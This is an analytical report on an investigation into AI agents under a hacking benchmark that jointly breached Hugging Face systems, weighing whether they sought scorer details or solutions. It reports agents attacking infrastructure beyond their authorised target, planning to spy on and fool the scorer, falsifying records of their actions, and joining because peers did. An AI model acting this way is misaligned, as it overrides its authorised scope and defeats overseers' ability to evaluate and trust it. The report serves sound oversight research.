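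Some of this work required volunteers, since an experiment could ruin an agent's own chance of passing. An agent, KAM1196A, promised to run one, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its private reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it cited fairness and the benefit to the others and concluded, "We'll honor." The investigators' account came from an analysis agent, which did not establish whether KAM1196A then ran the experiment.

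Agent 53927 announced on the board that it would attempt a risky experiment and report the result, but it never posted a report. Its transcript ends right after the experiment, so the agent probably crashed before it could report. An auditor who read only the board would have seen a broken promise and judged the agent unfairly.

In another case, an agent called 49903 suggested that agents leave behind a small program that would collect information about the scorer after they finished. Several others tried it. Near the end of its own task, 49903 prepared a version too, but deleted it minutes before submitting. In its reasoning, it judged that the risk of failing its task outweighed the likely benefit. The agent may have been sincere when it made the suggestion and changed its mind later, since other agents had gathered evidence in the meantime.

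The agents could not always be sure who had written a message. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing keys to sign their messages. This helped against forgery, but an agent could still sign an insincere message.

The agents' private reasoning showed that they often recognised the attack as unintended, which their actions had left unclear. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often described their own behaviour or that of others this way, and the investigators found none that took the attack for part of the task. This contradicts a suggestion in Fortune (2026), published before the investigators' findings, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious, but most of the agents that expressed such doubts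 carried on.

### The scorer or the solutions

Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked, more than by stealing answers. The best evidence is that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They hesitated to submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. A stolen list of flags would have been useless to them. Most of the board's activity in the day and a half before the attack concerned ways to fool the scorer, and information about how it worked would have been valuable for that.

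This argument is weaker against the version of the answer-seeking explanation in which agents were looking for solutions rather than flags. A solution to an ExploitGym task is a method of exploiting the specified flaw, and agents could compute a flag without such a method. An honest solution would have satisfied even the strict scorer they imagined. However, many agents were already very confident that their tasks had no solution, so they had less reason to look for one.

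To measure the motives directly, the investigators had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Each of the 100 could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
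| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent a primary motive. For about 60 percent, it was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 percent, it was to get solutions or other agents' records.

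The 60 percent depends on how the analyst ranked two motives that most of the agents had mentioned. Of the 100 agents, 97 had the first motive and 89 the second, so at least 86 had both. If the analyst wrongly ranked the scorer first for 15 of the 60 agents, the two motives would tie at 45 each. The investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they consider the boundary between these motives often ambiguous. All 100 agents joined within about an hour, so they may not represent the 700.

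The reasoning of JAN183411, a leading coordinator of the attack, shows how hard it can be to rank motives. The agent hoped to find hidden logs of earlier attempts at its exact task, thought that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, and added that it could help the other agents. One could label this a search for solutions, exploration or help for others. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share.

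One agent's behaviour gives some independent support to the idea that the attack served the wider effort to cheat. The agent had assigned others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and ExploitGym's target programs, which it hoped to replace with easier ones. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had less reason to stop. But this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

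### Rival explanations

OpenAI describes the motive somewhat differently. In its technical report, it calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations and says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Fortune had likewise reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

The accounts differ in emphasis but do not directly contradict each other. One early target was a collection of another model's attempts at a similar test. It might have contained a solution, information about scoring, or both, so the agents could have started by looking for solutions and then looked mainly for information about the scorer. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, so agreement between the two would not count as two independent findings. Wijk and colleagues had not seen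 OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

Another possibility is that many agents joined because others had. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly took part. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, the scorer might have mattered to the few agents that set the direction, while the rest went along. The table lists an assignment or a division of labour among the motives of only 25 of its 100 agents, but others could have followed their peers without saying so in writing.

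A reader commenting on an investigator's Planned Obsolescence post proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This explains the agents' interest in both the scorer and the solutions, since either could help an agent pass. It explains less well why some agents sacrificed their own chances for others. Some of these agents, though, thought that they had already lost. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to a sacrifice. Such an agent had little to lose by helping others, so its sacrifice is weak evidence of how it would have acted with a real chance of passing.

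### Why the attack fits more than one goal

Suppose the investigators had lost the reasoning text and had to work from actions alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide the explanation of an agent's behaviour into a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each outcome to the agent, and a planner *p*, which turns values into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and many pairs produce the same one:

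| Value of joining the attack (staying out is worth 0) | Decision procedure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the best option | Joins |
| −1 | Choose the worst option | Joins |
| 0 | Join, whatever the values | Joins |

In the first line, the agent wanted to join. In the second, it wanted to stay out but always chooses the action that serves its goals worst. In the third, it has no goal at all. More observations of the same kind do not help to decide between these explanations, because one can construct such pairs for any behaviour, however complicated.

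Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the odd pairs, because these pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account of an agent with particular goals and weaknesses would probably be more complicated, so a preference for simplicity could even count against it.

People nonetheless infer each other's goals all the time, usually successfully, by assuming that others choose sensible means to their ends. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can work, but argue that an observer has to supply them because they cannot be derived from the behaviour. The assumption of rationality rules out the second and third lines of the table, and few investigators would object to that.

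Assuming that agents choose sensible means to their goals does not settle the dispute about the breach, because an agent that wanted to understand the scorer and one that wanted solutions both had a reason to join. The assumption is also doubtful for these agents, which often joined without working out how the attack would help.

The chain of thought reduces this ambiguity, but the theorem still applies, because writing is also something the agent does. An auditor who infers a motive from "I want to see how the scorer works" has to assume that the text reflects what drives the agent, and studies of faithfulness give reason to doubt that. The assumption has some support here. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but they wrote freely about cheating, and a search of all the transcripts found no evidence that they tried to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool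 the scorer. They were therefore unlikely to be hiding a motive from a reader, although they could still have been wrong about which motive was stronger.

### Hedging, speculation and a label in the simulation

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, April 2026), an economic study, starts from the same difficulty. A trader who bets on a fall in airline shares may be protecting an existing investment in airlines (hedging) or speculating on the fall, and the trade is identical in both cases. The study tested whether a trader could make its reasons credible by attaching claims that a risk manager can check.

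Both agents ran on GPT-4.1. In each episode, the simulation gave the trader a true intent, either "hedge" or "speculate", along with risk figures and limits. The trader proposed a trade and could attach a short explanation and four claims, which covered its intent, its confidence, and whether two measures of risk were within bounds. The manager audited the proposal with probability *q* by comparing some or all of the claims with the truth. It usually rejected borderline trades that came without claims.

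The claims raised the manager's approval rate for borderline trades from at most about 9 percent to more than 96 percent, and less than 1 percent of all the trades it then approved broke the rules.

But the borderline cases were easier than they sound, because Bańka and Chudziak generated all of them as hedges that complied with the limits. A manager that approved every one would have made no mistakes. The high approval rate shows that the claims made the manager less cautious, but it cannot show that the manager learned to distinguish hedgers from speculators with identical trades.

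The audits may not have mattered much either. Approvals were just as high and as safe when *q* was 0 and the manager checked nothing. Bańka and Chudziak also tried to tempt the trader to cheat by raising its reward for an approved trade to 2 and lowering the penalty for detection to 1. At an audit rate of 30 percent, a cheat would on average gain at least

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1

before the small cost of writing the explanation. By their own formula, cheating therefore paid, yet only 0.4 percent of approvals were bad. They credit the threat of audits for this, but a trader that weighed the payoffs would not have found the threat sufficient. GPT-4.1 may simply have had little inclination to cheat.

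The simulation's main limitation for auditing motives is that it includes the trader's intent as a label, which the researchers assigned before the trader acted. Checking the claim "my intent is to hedge" means comparing it with that label. A real risk manager could look for an investment that the trade protects, which would be good evidence of hedging. The Hugging Face investigators had no such label and nothing as clear as an investment to look for.

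### Situations in which the motives diverge

An observer can learn more from situations where two goals call for different actions. The breach may have produced some by accident. Many agents had already seen their own flag and believed this had ruined their chances, because the scorer would find it in their transcripts. Such an agent had little use for an honest solution unless it could also hide the evidence that it had seen the flag, but it still had good reason to study the scorer. If these agents searched Hugging Face's data for the same things as agents that had not seen their flags, that would be evidence that finding solutions was not the main motive.

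The files agents opened first would be more informative about their motives than how many of each group joined, which would reveal little because nearly all of them did. An agent that went straight to files about scoring and ignored attempts at its own task was probably not looking for a solution. The investigators could have tested this on the transcripts they already had. People who did not know the 60 percent figure could also have classified a few dozen of the 100 agents by hand to measure how often the analysis agents had ranked the motives wrongly.

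Stronger evidence would require running the agents again in a sealed copy of the test, with an imitation of Hugging Face, and removing one possible motive at a time. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Change to the test | Mainly wants to understand the scorer | Mainly wants a solution | Mainly follows other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Joins | Joins | Joins |
| The agent receives the scorer's code | Stays out | Joins | Joins |
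| The agent receives proof that no solution exists | Joins | Stays out | Joins |
| The agent can attack but does not see others doing so | Joins | Joins | Stays out |

The scorer in this experiment would have to check transcripts, as the agents had expected OpenAI's to do. If researchers gave the agents the code of the scorer OpenAI actually used, the agents would see that they could submit the flag and pass, so they would stay out of Hugging Face whatever their motive had been.

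Researchers could restart an agent from its transcript just before it joined, change one fact, and let it continue many times, without recreating the whole week. Suppose an auditor initially thinks the scorer explanation is twice as likely as the search for solutions. The auditor also thinks a sharp drop in participation after agents receive the scorer's code is four times as likely under the scorer explanation as under the other. Observing the drop would raise the odds of the scorer explanation from 2:1 to 8:1, or its probability from 67 to 89 percent. If the agents kept joining, the auditor would have to take the other explanations more seriously.

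METR has called for investigations of this breadth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal to ask whether an agent would have behaved even worse under different circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced its misbehaviour. The second question also bears on the rival explanations. If training rewarded agents for accepting one another's requests, it is more plausible that they went along with the group. The scope agreed between OpenAI and the investigators did not cover either question. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

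The main obstacle was that the investigators could not question the internal research model or run it again. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted it from research access. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that had just led an attack, but it ruled out the most informative experiment. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, and an experiment on Sol would have shown whether the method worked. But about 95 percent of the attackers ran on the internal model, and the promise games showed how differently two models can behave in the same situation.
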